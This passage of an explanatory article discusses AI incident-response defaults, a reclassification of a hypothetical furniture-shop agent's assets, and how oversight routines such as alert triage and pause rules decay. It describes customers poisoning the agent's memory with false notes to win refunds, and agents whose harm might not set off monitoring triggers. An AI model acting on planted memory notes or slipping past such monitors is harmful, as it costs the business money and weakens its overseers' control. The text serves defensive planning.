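Large pauses can be very disruptive. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Tools that stop only the suspicious job reduce the disruption, so a company can pause on weaker evidence.

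The default also influences what people do before an alert. If work stops whenever there is doubt, a researcher who wants to finish a run has a reason to write down which systems the test may use, so that responders can clear a false alert quickly. If work continues by default, the researcher gains nothing by making the run easier to investigate. Stopping by default also means that an on-call engineer doesn't have to justify halting an expensive run on a Saturday.

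### Reclassifying a customer-service agent

A team can check its categories by asking, for each part of an agent, who can change it, what would happen then, who would notice, and how fast the team could undo the change.

A hypothetical online furniture shop has an agent that answers 100 customers an hour. The shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The agent can check delivery dates and give refunds of up to $100, a limit that the payment software enforces. Its memory consists of notes that it saves from conversations and reads in later ones. The shop classifies its assets as ordinary, restricted or critical.

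| Item | Who can change it? | What would then happen? | Who would notice? | How fast can the shop undo it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nine people in marketing | Customers get wrong advice about returns | Customers, within four hours | 10 minutes | Ordinary → restricted |
| Weights | Two engineers | The agent behaves differently with everyone | Software that compares the file with the developer's original every night | One hour | Restricted (no change) |
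| Memory | Any customer, by chatting | False notes win refunds in later conversations | Nobody before the quarterly audit | Weeks, because staff must check every note | Ordinary → critical |
| Permission to give refunds | Three administrators | With a higher limit, the agent pays out large sums | The accounts department, the next morning | One minute, but the money may be gone | Restricted → critical |
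| Permission to check delivery dates | Three administrators | With wider access, the agent sees more dates and order numbers | Possibly nobody | One minute | Ordinary (no change) |

A bad prompt would affect about 420 conversations before the shop restored the old one. That is embarrassing but not disastrous, so the prompt moves up only one level, and two people now have to approve each change. The weights stay at their current level because anyone can download the same file and the shop already checks for tampering.

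Memory moves up the most. The shop had treated the notes as chat records, but they influence what the agent does and any customer can add to them. If customers used false notes to get five $80 refunds a day, the shop would lose $36,000 in the 90 days before an audit. Checking the notes every week would limit the loss to about $2,800. The shop could also require the agent to base refunds on the order database instead of its notes, which would remove most of the problem.

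The refund permission moves up because the shop can't undo a payment as easily as it can change a setting back. Twenty fraudulent refunds of $5,000 overnight would cost $100,000. The shop might therefore raise the limit only after a day's delay and approval from the accounts department.

The answers in the "who would notice" column are the most likely to be wrong. The shop can test them by making a harmless change, such as adding an unusual greeting to the prompt, and timing how long somebody takes to report it. If nobody reports it within a day, the prompt belongs in a higher category or needs an alarm.

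### When a remedy becomes a routine

Any of these remedies can become less effective over time. If 98 of every 100 severe alerts are false, responders may settle on a standard explanation that lets them clear any alert within 30 minutes, and the pause rule will rarely stop anything. Rechecking a random sample of cleared alerts would expose this, as would occasionally planting an alert that staff should not clear.

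OpenAI's severity triggers also describe behaviour its agents showed in July. Agents that cause harm in some other way might not set off any of them, and staff may come to treat everything outside the list as safe. Responders therefore need permission to escalate something simply because they don't understand it.

Near-miss reporting fails if managers reward low report counts, which encourages silence, or high counts, which encourages trivial reports. An outside reviewer who examines the same documents every year may gradually adopt the company's view of what matters, especially if the company can withdraw access. Changing reviewers helps, but a new one needs time to learn how the company works.

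A team can easily complete the reclassification exercise by copying last year's table. The furniture shop should repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool, data source or model, rather than on a fixed date. An AI developer can repeat it at each staged review before releasing a model to staff and then to customers.

Teams could give each rule an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it and name a decision it has changed. A rule for rare emergencies, such as the pause rule, may be worth keeping even if it changes nothing for years, so a surprise drill is a better way to test it.
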